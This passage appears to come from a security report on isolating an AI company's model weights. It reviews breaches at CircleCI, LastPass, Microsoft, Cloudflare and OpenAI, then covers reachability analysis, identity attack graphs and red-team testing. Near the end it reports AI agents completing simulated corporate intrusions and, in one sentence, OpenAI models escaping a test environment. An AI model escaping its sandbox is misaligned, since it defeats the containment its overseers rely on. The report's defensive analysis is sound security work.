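CircleCI runs build pipelines for other software companies, so it stores many of their passwords, tokens and keys. On December 16, 2022, malware infected an engineer's laptop, and the antivirus software missed it. According to CircleCI, the malware stole a session cookie from a login that had already passed two-factor authentication, and the attacker used the cookie from another location.

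The engineer's regular duties included creating access tokens for production systems, so the attacker could create them too. The attacker did reconnaissance on December 19 and copied customers' secrets on December 22, six days after the infection. CircleCI had encrypted the stored data, but the attacker extracted the encryption keys from a running program.

A customer reported suspicious activity to CircleCI on December 29. CircleCI shut off the engineer's access on January 4, which was 19 days after the infection. Two hours later, it removed production access from nearly all its staff. By the time it published its account, fewer than five customers had reported intrusions into their other systems.

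Premise 4 failed because a session on an office laptop gave control over production systems. The conclusion was closer to true, since most of what the attacker did was within the engineer's authority, but that didn't help the customers. CircleCI has since required additional authentication from the few employees who keep production access, so a stolen session alone is not enough to reach production.

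### Two computers and three keys at LastPass

The LastPass breach of 2022 involved another computer besides the engineer's home machine with the outdated media program. *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025), from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, gives the fullest account. LastPass kept a backup of its customer database in Amazon's cloud. Reading the backup required an Amazon access key and a storage key. The storage key was encrypted, and four senior engineers kept its decryption key in their company password vaults.

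On August 11, 2022, an alert led LastPass to a developer's company laptop. An attacker had used the developer's successful login to enter the development environment and had copied 14 of about 200 source code repositories. The stolen data included a storage key, but only in encrypted form.

The next day, an attacker broke into the home computer of one of the four engineers. The engineer also used the computer for work and had linked a personal LastPass account to the company one, so the same master password opened both. Malware recorded the password as the engineer typed it, and the attacker bypassed the second factor with a stolen cookie that marked the device as trusted. The company vault contained the decryption key and the Amazon access key. According to LastPass, as quoted by Computer Weekly, the vault also held keys to other cloud storage and some critical database backups.

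LastPass was already responding to the first break-in. It replaced its Amazon access keys between August 16 and 18. It thought the storage key was safe because the decryption key was kept elsewhere. The attacker exported the engineer's vault on August 20 and copied data from the backup between August 19 and September 22.

Amazon's monitoring service raised an alert on October 15. Staff forwarded it to a mailing list that included only one LastPass employee. The others worked for GoTo, which LastPass was separating from. Nobody was sure who should respond, and the ICO found that LastPass's security operations team didn't learn of the alert for 18 days.

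The attacker obtained personal data about 1.6 million British LastPass customers. The passwords in customers' vaults were still encrypted, and the ICO saw no evidence that anyone had read them. The ICO fined LastPass £1.2 million for letting employees open work vaults on personal devices and link their personal and work accounts.

Premise 1 failed because the decisive attack began on a home computer outside any of the company's zones. Premise 2 failed because the vault provided a path from that computer to the backup, and the keys in the vault violated premise 4. Splitting the keys helped at first, since the attacker could not read the backup using the repositories alone, but one engineer's vault held both missing pieces. If staff at the example company can open the enclave's keys in a password manager at home, the enclave is only as secure as their home computers.

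### Storm-0558 and the missing signing key

In May and June 2023, the hacking group Storm-0558 read email from 22 organizations and from the individual accounts of more than 500 people. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, links the group to China. The victims included the US commerce secretary, and the group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

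The group forged login tokens with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and planned to retire in March 2021. The key was for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's mail system made it work for company and government accounts too.

Microsoft kept such keys in an isolated production environment with many of the protections proposed for the example facility. Staff needed dedicated accounts, secure workstations and hardware login keys, and couldn't use email or browse the web there. In September 2023, Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) offered an explanation of how the key had got out:

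1. In April 2021, the consumer signing system crashed and saved a snapshot of its memory, called a crash dump. A software fault left the key in the snapshot.
2. Staff moved the crash dump to a debugging environment on the corporate network, and scanning software didn't detect the key.
3. Storm-0558 took over the corporate account of an engineer who had access to that environment.

Microsoft called this the most probable explanation, although it no longer had logs that could show the theft. On March 12, 2024, it added a correction saying it had never found a crash dump containing the key. Its leading hypothesis was still that mistakes had let the key leave production and that the group had found it through the engineer's account.

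The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that Microsoft realized soon after publication that the first explanation was inaccurate. Microsoft admitted this to the board in November 2023 but published the correction only after repeated questions. The company had considered 46 hypotheses, including a quantum computer that could break the encryption. When the board finished its review, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key.

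The evidence about the engineer is better. In 2020, Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, a mobile network technology company. Microsoft believes Storm-0558 had already compromised an Affirmed engineer's device. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials, which the engineer used on the same device. The group copied a login token and was in Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021. Microsoft has no direct evidence that the group obtained the key through this intrusion.

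The board concluded that the 2023 intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It criticized Microsoft's security culture and the company's failure to detect the compromised device before connecting it to the corporate network. It also found that other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked.

If Microsoft's hypothesis is right, premises 3 and 4 both failed. In that case, Microsoft's own staff moved a signing key across the boundary through a route for debugging files, so the attacker didn't have to break through from outside. Anyone who found the key on the corporate network could use it to access almost any mailbox in Microsoft's email service.

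A similar mistake could happen in the example facility if a researcher sent a crash dump to the office through the export machine. A key takes up only a few kilobytes, so no limit on data volume would stop it. Engineers should examine crash dumps inside the zone where the crash happened. Microsoft now prohibits moving them out of production.

### Refused connections at Cloudflare

The intruder who broke into Cloudflare in November 2023 started with credentials stolen from Okta, which provides sign-in services. Cloudflare had detected the Okta attackers in its own systems in October, more than a day before Okta warned it. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas admit in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that Cloudflare then overlooked four of the thousands of credentials it needed to replace, because staff wrongly thought they were unused.

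Those credentials gave the attacker access to corporate systems, including the bug tracker, where one account had administrative rights. The attacker searched the wiki for terms like "remote access" and "secret", and opened 202 of its 194,100 pages. They also created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's, installed remote-control software, and viewed 120 source code repositories, 76 of which they prepared for download. Cloudflare couldn't tell whether the copies had left its network, so it treated them as stolen.

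The attacker also tried to reach a console server in a São Paulo data center that Cloudflare hadn't opened yet. The access rule that should have blocked the attempt wasn't in force, but it failed anyway. Attempts to access the build, monitoring and network configuration systems also failed.

On November 23, the attacker added an account to an administrator group, which triggered an alert two minutes later. Cloudflare disabled the account within another 35 minutes and ended all the attacker's access the next day, ten days after the attacker began probing. The security company CrowdStrike investigated separately and found nothing that Cloudflare had missed.

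Prince and colleagues credit zero-trust tools, firewall rules and hardware security keys. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in that explanation because it sells zero-trust products, but the refused attempts are good evidence that some combination of these controls worked. Premise 4 held for the systems that mattered most. Premise 2 came close to failing because an unenforced rule had left open a path to the console server.

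During the cleanup, Cloudflare replaced more than 5,000 credentials, physically separated its test systems, and sent the São Paulo equipment back to the manufacturers. The manufacturers found no sign of tampering, but Cloudflare replaced the hardware anyway.

### Signing certificates at OpenAI

Malicious TanStack packages published on May 11, 2026 infected two employee devices on OpenAI's corporate network. Two days later, OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reported that the malware had entered some of the source code repositories the employees could access and copied a limited number of credentials. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had used the credentials or reached production systems, user data or intellectual property.

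The repositories also contained the certificates that OpenAI uses to sign its apps. With one of these, an attacker could make malware look like an official OpenAI app. This is at least a partial failure of premise 4, because certificates accessible from an office laptop gave authority over customers' computers, which are outside the corporate zone. OpenAI replaced the certificates but gave Mac users until June 12 to update, because revoking the old certificate immediately could have blocked new installations.

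OpenAI was already rolling out a setting that makes devices wait before installing newly released packages. OpenAI says its updated settings would have prevented the download, but the two devices didn't have them yet. A gradual rollout like this could start with the devices of people whose repositories contain signing keys.

### Research agents in Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure program, which authorizes outside researchers to test the company's systems. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents got in through other companies' software for administration, sales, HR and IT. They reached salary information, meeting transcripts and Slack messages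 about Anthropic's advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed that the agents accessed a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems but said they never reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and it cut off access the same day. Anthropic also said Cathedral overstated the national security implications and didn't disclose all its testing. Cathedral said it had minimized its access to data. Chowdhary notes that neither account has been independently verified.

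The test provides a lot of evidence about the corporate zone but little about its boundary with the training systems. Researchers who access as little data as possible may never try to reach the weights, so premises 2 to 4 remain largely untested. The Slack messages alone could be valuable to a competitor.

### Other AI companies in 2026

An attacker can also misuse a model without stealing it. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that members of a Discord group had gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on the day of its debut. One of them had links to an outside vendor.

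Besides Fireworks, three suppliers of infrastructure and tools for software developers had disclosed hacks by early November. Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, describes a trend of attackers stealing access tokens for AI services and using AI tools to speed up their attacks.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Where the attacker started | Furthest point reported | Time | Premises |
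|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Contractor's account | Office tools and name-lookup settings | Not published | 4 may have held |
| CircleCI | Engineer's laptop | Customers' secrets in production | 6 days to theft, 19 to lockout | 4 failed |
| LastPass | Developer's laptop and engineer's home computer | Backup of the customer database | About 7 days from the home computer to the first copying | 1, 2 and 4 failed |
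| Storm-0558 | Device from an acquired company | Government and company email | About two years from the corporate intrusion to the email theft | 3 and 4 probably failed |
| Cloudflare | Credentials stolen from a supplier | Wiki, bug tracker and source code | 10 days until removal | 4 held for critical systems |
| OpenAI | Two employee devices | Source code repositories with signing certificates | Disclosed within 2 days | 4 partly failed |
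| Anthropic | Outside business software | Sales, HR and IT systems | Under 12 hours | 2 to 4 largely untested |

Premise 4 is the weakest of the four. In six of the seven cases, the attackers relied on valid credentials or sessions, and the Anthropic account doesn't name the flaws the agents exploited. None of the victims describes an attacker defeating a firewall between the office and production. The intruders at MITRE exploited a flaw in a gateway, so network devices still need protection, but an AI company should probably look for misplaced credentials before it buys better firewalls.

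Attackers also use office documents to plan their next steps. Storm-0558 searched Microsoft's files for information about identity systems and cloud management, and the intruder at Cloudflare read about password resets and remote access. Google told the US review board that the attackers behind Operation Aurora had looked for the source code of login systems and for the engineers who worked on it. The example company should keep its network plans, firewall rules and recovery procedures for the cluster inside the management zone, where someone on an office laptop can't read them.

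CircleCI took 19 days to lock out its attacker. In that time, a thief copying data at one megabit per second could take the compressed version of the example model. Under RAND's suggested ceiling, the thief could copy about one gigabyte over the same period.

Of the three cases of containment, Cloudflare's provides the strongest evidence, because the company recorded attempts to go further and saw them fail. The malware at OpenAI mainly collected credentials, and Cathedral was doing authorized research, so neither case shows what would have happened if a determined attacker had gone after the weights.

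### What the public record leaves out

These seven cases show how a premise can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does, because companies can't disclose intrusions they never noticed and may not disclose the others unless the law requires it. Careless attackers are also overrepresented. Uber's intruder announced the break-in on Slack, while someone stealing model weights would have every reason to stay hidden.

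Victims also decide what to publish and when. Uber's most detailed update appeared four days after its first public statement, while the investigation was still under way, and gives no timeline of the attacker's movements. For months, Microsoft did not correct an explanation it knew was inaccurate, and readers might never have learned of the problem without an official inquiry. Such inquiries are rare and rely heavily on information the victim provides.

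A company's statement that it found "no evidence" of access is only as reliable as its logs. The State Department discovered the Storm-0558 intrusion with a detailed mailbox log that Microsoft sold only as part of a premium license. The Commerce Department hadn't bought that license, so it couldn't examine past access itself. Microsoft first dated the theft there to June 21, 2023, but logs it provided later showed access on June 6. The Cyber Safety Review Board also heard that the campaign might have started earlier than Microsoft's published date of May 15, because that date reflected how long Microsoft kept its logs.

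Attackers can also destroy evidence. At LastPass, the intruder removed traces of their activity from the developer's laptop, which had a scheduled operating system upgrade at the same time, and investigators never found out how the intruder got in.

An AI company that says nobody reached its weights should also say which systems recorded access to them and how far back those records go. If Storm-0558 took the signing key in 2021, it waited about two years to use it, so a company that deletes its storage logs after 30 days couldn't rule out a similar theft.

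## Testing whether the separation holds

A company can test whether its zones are separate before an intruder gets in. It can test three properties, each of which needs its own method. Reachability is whether a packet can get from machine A to machine B. Control is whether someone with an identity on A can make B do something. Detection is whether anyone at the company would notice. CircleCI's engineer was supposed to have both reachability and control, so a firewall test would have found nothing wrong. Detection did fail, because the company learned of the theft from a customer.

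### Calculating where packets can go

Reachability analysis uses the devices' settings to calculate which packets would arrive, without sending any. Testers can also send packets and see which ones arrive, but trying all 65,536 ports on 9,000 BMCs takes about 590 million attempts from just one laptop.

*Header Space Analysis* (Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown, 2012) sets out a general method that treats a packet's header, which holds its addresses and other delivery information, as a string of bits. A set of headers is written with an x wherever a bit can be either 0 or 1, so 10xx stands for four headers. Two sets overlap if they agree at every position where neither has an x. The overlap of 10xx and x01x is 101x, while 10xx and 11xx do not overlap because their second bits differ.

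Each device becomes a function T. It takes a header and the port where the packet arrives, and returns the headers and ports that come out. A firewall's function returns nothing for a packet that the firewall drops, and an address translator's function returns a changed header. Another function, Γ, moves the packet along a cable to the next device. For a path through n devices, what arrives at B is

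Tₙ(Γ(Tₙ₋₁(… Γ(T₁(h, p)) …)))

where h is the set of headers that A sends and p is the port where they enter the network. The analysis has five steps:

1. Start with every header that A could send.
2. Apply the first device's function, which removes the packets it blocks and rewrites the others as necessary.
3. Follow the cables and do the same at each later device, on every possible path.
4. Combine whatever arrives at B. If nothing is left, no packet from A can reach B.
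5. If something is left, run the functions backwards to find out what A would have to send.

Testing every L-bit header individually would take 2^L steps. The method is much faster because it processes together all the headers that a device treats the same way.

To test a zoning plan, the company runs this calculation for every pair of zones that should not communicate. The example facility's original flow table closed 19 of its 30 directed pairs, so 19 queries should return nothing. The company also needs to query the open pairs to check, for example, that a conduit for logins carries nothing else.

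### Two sensible rules that expose a BMC

Suppose the example company's laptops have addresses beginning with 10.1, and every address beginning with 10.20 belongs to the access zone. Researchers open notebooks in their browsers, so the perimeter firewall lets laptops connect to any 10.20 address on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic.

Later the company assigns its BMCs the unused top quarter of the 10.20 range and puts them behind their own firewall. The management servers are spread over several ranges, so that firewall accepts connections on port 443 from any internal address. The administrator who writes the rule expects the perimeter firewall to stop the laptops.

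| | Source | Destination | Port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter firewall permits | 10.1.0.0 to 10.1.255.255 | 10.20.0.0 to 10.20.255.255 | 443 |
| BMC firewall permits | 10.0.0.0 to 10.255.255.255 | 10.20.192.0 to 10.20.255.255 | 443 |
| Packets that pass both | 10.1.0.0 to 10.1.255.255 | 10.20.192.0 to 10.20.255.255 | 443 |

The bottom row should be empty, but it contains every laptop and every BMC. Redfish uses port 443, so an attacker on any laptop could now try the MegaRAC flaw, which can be exploited without a password. A reviewer who looked at either rule alone would probably approve it. The fix is to list the management servers' addresses in the second rule, so that the two source ranges no longer overlap.

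### What the tools have found

Kazemian and colleagues tried their method on Stanford University's backbone, which had 757,000 forwarding entries and 1,500 firewall rules. Checking what could pass from the student dormitories' router to the computer science department's took 13 seconds on a laptop and showed that the intended restrictions held. A separate check found loops in which packets for ten addresses would have circled between routers until they expired. Network managers had also told the researchers that they kept old rules because they were afraid to remove them. The tool lets a manager see the effect of deleting a rule before doing it.

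The same method can test whether traffic leaks between VLANs or similar divisions. Even if two divisions have no headers in common, traffic can cross between them when a device rewrites a header. NVIDIA's cluster design would be a good place to run this test because it has three networks on shared switches.

Batfish reads configuration files before anyone installs them and predicts how the network will forward packets. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis* describes the tool's first trial, on two university networks whose operators knew of no errors. On one of them, someone had misspelled the name of a list that was supposed to filter a department's route announcements. The router found no list by that name and accepted every announcement, so the department could have diverted traffic meant for other departments. The operators fixed that error but left some others because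 the repair was complicated or might break something else.

Batfish is now fast enough for routine use. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) reports tests on 11 real networks. The largest had 2,735 devices and nearly 16 million routes, and Batfish could model it and answer 100 queries in five minutes. In one case, an engineer thought a change affected two devices, but Batfish showed that it affected ten. *S2* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier for networks of more than 10,000 switches, so the size of an AI cluster is no longer a good reason to skip this kind of test.

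Microsoft's cloud has used a similar tool, SecGuru, since 2013. *Automated Analysis and Debugging of Network Connectivity Policies* (Jayaraman, Bjørner and colleagues, 2016) explains that SecGuru turns firewall rules into logical formulas and compares them with contracts, which are statements of what traffic a device must allow or deny. One important contract requires management interfaces to be closed to everyone except trusted services. SecGuru continuously checks thousands of routers and firewalls. When one stops matching its contract, it is often because an administrator changed something while debugging a live problem.

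Contracts also make it safer to clean up old rules. Microsoft had a list of more than 3,000 rules at the edge of its network, built up by hand over several years. Engineers wrote contracts for the traffic they understood, removed rules in stages and checked at each stage that the contracts still held. They cut the list to fewer than 1,000 rules without a major outage.

SecGuru can show an administrator what a short rule permits. Many devices have a rule for "established" traffic, which is supposed to let replies back in. Jayaraman and colleagues found that, on a device that doesn't track connections, this rule admits all valid TCP packets from any address, except packets that open a connection.

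Checking a very large network as a whole is difficult because the settings change while a tool is collecting them. *Validating datacenters at scale* (Padhye, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by giving each device its own contract, derived from its place in the design, so that many servers can check the devices in parallel. This method suits a training cluster, where hundreds of racks are nearly identical, better than an office network that has grown piece by piece.

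On AWS, a tool called Tiros does the same for rented networks. It can identify, for example, which machines accept SSH connections from the internet. Backes, Bayless and colleagues, in *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks*, ran it on 10,000 randomly chosen customer networks, and its faster solver never took more than 2.6 seconds. Most artificial test networks were still manageable at 100,000 machines, but one with only 10,000 took that solver almost an hour because it had so many separate paths. The hedge fund Bridgewater uses Tiros to prove that new designs contain no path for taking data out. Backes and colleagues don't say how many errors the tool found in customers' networks, so their results are better evidence of its speed than of its benefit.

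### What reachability analysis misses

The calculation is only as accurate as its model of each device. Most of Batfish's modeling errors came from settings whose effects the manufacturers had never documented, although Brown and colleagues had expected trouble from differences between software versions. AWS's current Reachability Analyzer uses the Tiros model, according to *Debugging network reachability with blocked paths*. AWS's *How Reachability Analyzer works* lists firewall rules that the tool doesn't support, including those based on domain names. A company that controls egress with a list of approved domains would have to test that list another way.

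A tool that examines snapshots also misses any rule added and removed between snapshots. *Real Time Network Policy Checking using Header Space Analysis* (Kazemian, Chang and colleagues, 2013) extends the method to check changes as they happen. This helps only if every change goes through the system being checked, and Brown and colleagues found that changes outside the normal process are common in most networks.

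A reachability tool may find a path without explaining it well. Cloud networks often filter traffic twice, once at the subnet and again at the machine. *An Algebra for Two-Layer Cloud Filtering* (2026) points out that existing analyzers don't identify which filtering rules are redundant or never take effect, or why. An administrator could therefore misjudge which rule blocks traffic, and delete one that seems redundant but was doing the blocking.

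Some paths, such as the channel on the circuit board between a compute server and its own BMC, don't appear in any network configuration, so someone has to know about them and add them to the model by hand. InfiniBand partitions also need their own model, though header space analysis can in principle handle any protocol.

Writing down what everyone assumes may be the most useful habit. *Checking Beliefs in Dynamic Networks* (Lopes, Bjørner and colleagues, 2014) calls such assumptions beliefs, for example that nobody can reach the internal controllers from the internet. If a belief turns out to be false, there is either an error or an unrecorded exception, and premise 2 of the argument for zoning fails in both cases.

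### Identity attack graphs

Tiros can trace paths an attacker could take through several machines. Backes and colleagues define one machine as able to tunnel to another if it can open an SSH connection to it, either directly or through a chain of other machines. With this definition, Tiros finds every chain of open ports, but an attacker also needs a key or password at each step.

An identity attack graph uses arrows to show which accounts, groups and machines can control others. An arrow can mean that an account belongs to a group, may reset another account's password, administers a server, or has left a login token in a machine's memory. BloodHound, which penetration testers released in 2016, collects these relationships from a company's directory and searches for the shortest path to an administrator.

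The example company can combine the two kinds of analysis. It starts by assuming the attacker controls one laptop and the credentials on it, then applies the same rule repeatedly. If packets can get from a machine the attacker controls to another machine, and the attacker has a credential that machine accepts, the attacker gains it and every credential on it. Credentials that can reset passwords or change groups also give the attacker more accounts. The calculation ends when a round adds nothing new, and the result is everything the attacker could control under the model.

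A network can pass a reachability test and still be poorly separated. Every packet on the path from the help desk to the checkpoint store uses a permitted conduit, so header space analysis detects no violation.

Conversely, an office administrator may have rights on a storage server that no office machine can reach. An attacker can't use those rights today, but the company should still remove them, because a single bad firewall rule would make them usable.

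Identity graphs go out of date quickly. An administrator who logs in to a researcher's laptop for ten minutes can leave a credential there, and a tool that collects data at night may never record it. The graph also omits passwords in chat messages, scripts and crash dumps unless someone searches for them separately. A scan of the company directory would have missed the home computer in the LastPass breach.

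### How an assumed-breach exercise works

Neither kind of analysis can show whether staff would notice an intruder. An assumed-breach exercise tests this by giving testers the access a real attacker is expected to get. The testers don't spend weeks on phishing, so they have more time to test the network's internal boundaries.

| Part | Choice for the example company |
|---|---|
| Starting point | A researcher's normal laptop, signed in, with the usual software and permissions |
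| Goal | Read a marked file in the checkpoint store, then get a harmless file out of the cluster |
| Limits | No real weights, no changes to BMC firmware, and nothing that could stop a training run |
| Who knows | A few managers who can halt the exercise, but not the security staff on duty |
| Measures | Furthest zone, time to each crossing, time to the first useful alert, time until the team is locked out, and data taken out |

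The harmless file should contain about 144 GB of random data, to match the compressed size of the example model. If the one-gigabyte quota works, the transfer stops after less than 1 percent of the file. The testers should also try several accounts and every exit, because otherwise a quota that covers only the usual transfer machine would pass the test.

If the security staff catch the testers on the first day, the company has learned that it can detect an intrusion on its laptops, but it hasn't tested whether storage is protected. The managers can then give the testers a login in the next zone and let them continue. The managers should record the two parts separately, so nobody later claims that the testers got from a laptop to the checkpoints unaided.

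An exercise proves that certain paths work but can't rule out others, because the testers stop when they reach the goal or run out of time. They also obey limits that an attacker would ignore.

### CISA's red team assessments

CISA runs long exercises against government agencies and companies and publishes accounts of some of them without naming the organization. Three of these accounts show how far a capable team can get:

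| Published | Organization | Way in | Furthest point | What blocked the team | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Large critical infrastructure operator | Phishing | Several sites, and machines next to sensitive business systems | A second-factor prompt at one system, and lack of time at another | None, even when the team tried to cause an alarm |
| July 2024 | Federal civilian agency | Unpatched web server, then phishing | The whole Windows domain and a partner organization | Missing credentials between the server's network and the Windows network | None for about five months |
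| November 2024 | Critical infrastructure operator | Web shell left over from an earlier security test | The whole domain and several sensitive business systems | Security controls stopped the phishing attempt | Early signs found, but a slow response |

In the third case, CISA's team used a web shell, a hidden page that lets an outsider run commands on a server, to gain a foothold in the buffer zone between the internet and the internal network. A badly configured file share in that zone let the team read users' home directories, which contained private SSH keys. The example company's old office file server could expose keys in the same way.

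The federal agency's case contains the best evidence for separate identities. The team fully controlled the Solaris systems where it started, but couldn't get from there to Windows without credentials. It then used phishing emails to enter the Windows side directly, where it found an unprotected administrator password. A company that tested only from the Solaris side would have concluded that the separation held and missed the second route.

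A firewall alone did not keep the team from its main targets in any of the three cases. Detection was worse than containment, with two of the organizations failing to notice skilled intruders for all or most of an exercise. The three organizations aren't a random sample and none was an AI company, so the results can't be used to estimate a failure rate. But a company that has never tested its own detection has little reason to assume it would do better.

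### The payment card standard

Companies that handle payment cards already have to test their network segmentation if they use it to keep other systems out of the scope of PCI DSS, their industry's standard. The standard doesn't require segmentation, but companies that rely on it this way must have a penetration test at least once a year, and after any change to the segmentation, to confirm that it works. Service providers must do this every six months. The tester can be an employee but must be independent of the people who run the systems.

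The rule about changes is the more valuable. If a bad firewall rule appears on a random day, a yearly test finds it after six months on average, while a nightly configuration check finds it after about half a day. AWS uses Tiros to produce part of its evidence for payment card audits, which shows that auditors can accept calculated results alongside tests.

Testers often scan the card systems from the other networks and report any open port, which shows only whether those systems can be reached. A company can pass this test even if its office help desk can reset the passwords of people who administer the card systems.

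### Measuring how much segmentation helps

Researchers have tried to measure the benefit, mostly with graphs of simulated or recorded networks. In 2022, a group at Macquarie University in Australia compared networks before and after dividing them into very small zones. Measures of exposure and resistance to attack improved by 60 to 90 percent. These measures describe features of the graph, such as how many machines are connected and how long the attack paths are. Removing nine of ten paths may make little difference to an attacker who needs only one to reach the checkpoints.

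In 2009, Microsoft researchers analyzed logins and administrative rights in an organization with several hundred thousand users and machines. Their tool, Heat-ray, suggested changes to security groups that would leave 96 percent fewer machines from which an attacker could start a large-scale takeover. The researchers calculated this reduction from real data, but they did not test it by having attackers try the network before and after the changes.

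The results of both kinds of model depend heavily on assumptions about failures. Suppose three boundaries stand between a laptop and the checkpoints, and an attacker has a 10 percent chance of getting through each. If those chances are independent, the attacker has a 0.1 percent chance of getting through all three. Adding a 5 percent chance that the attacker takes over a directory all three boundaries rely on raises the overall chance to about 5.1 percent, some fifty times as high. The seven intrusions suggest that attackers usually get through using shared credentials, so a study that treats boundaries as independent will probably overstate how much protection an extra one adds.

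A better experiment would build the same network with and without zones, then run the same attackers against both versions many times, with defenders present. Human testers are too expensive for this and remember what they learned in previous rounds. Both problems are smaller with AI agents.

### AI agents on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute measures how well AI models can hack by testing them on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built to be attacked. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network. The attack takes 32 steps, from initial exploration to full control, and includes stealing credentials and moving between machines.

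AI models have improved quickly on this test. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. In April 2026, the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a larger budget, had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. Stronger models have been released since then.

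The range has no active defenders, and an agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The results therefore show what an agent can reach and control, but not whether it would be detected. The range also doesn't reproduce an AI facility with an enclave, hardware limits on outgoing data and separate accounts. A real network is usually larger and messier, which could slow an agent down or give it more forgotten credentials to find. Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours, which suggests that the skill carries over to real corporate networks.

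If an AI agent can try a whole attack path in hours, a company should test its network separation more than once a year. Yearly tests made sense when a skilled attack took a team weeks and few groups could afford one. With such an agent, an attacker can repeat the attempt after every software update and could exploit a mistake that lasts only a week.

The example company could run reachability checks before every change to a firewall or switch, and again each night on the settings in use on the devices. It could rebuild the identity graph daily and treat any new path to the checkpoints as an incident. Every week, agents could try to get from a laptop to the checkpoints on a copy of the network that contains no real weights. Human testers would still run an exercise once or twice a year, mainly to test the people who respond to alarms and to try approaches the agents hadn't tried.

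Agents used for testing could escape from the copy, as OpenAI's models did from a test environment in July 2026. The copy therefore needs a boundary at least as strong as the one it imitates, with separate hardware, no shared package mirror and no credentials that work anywhere else. The company should run the reachability queries on that boundary before it lets an agent in.
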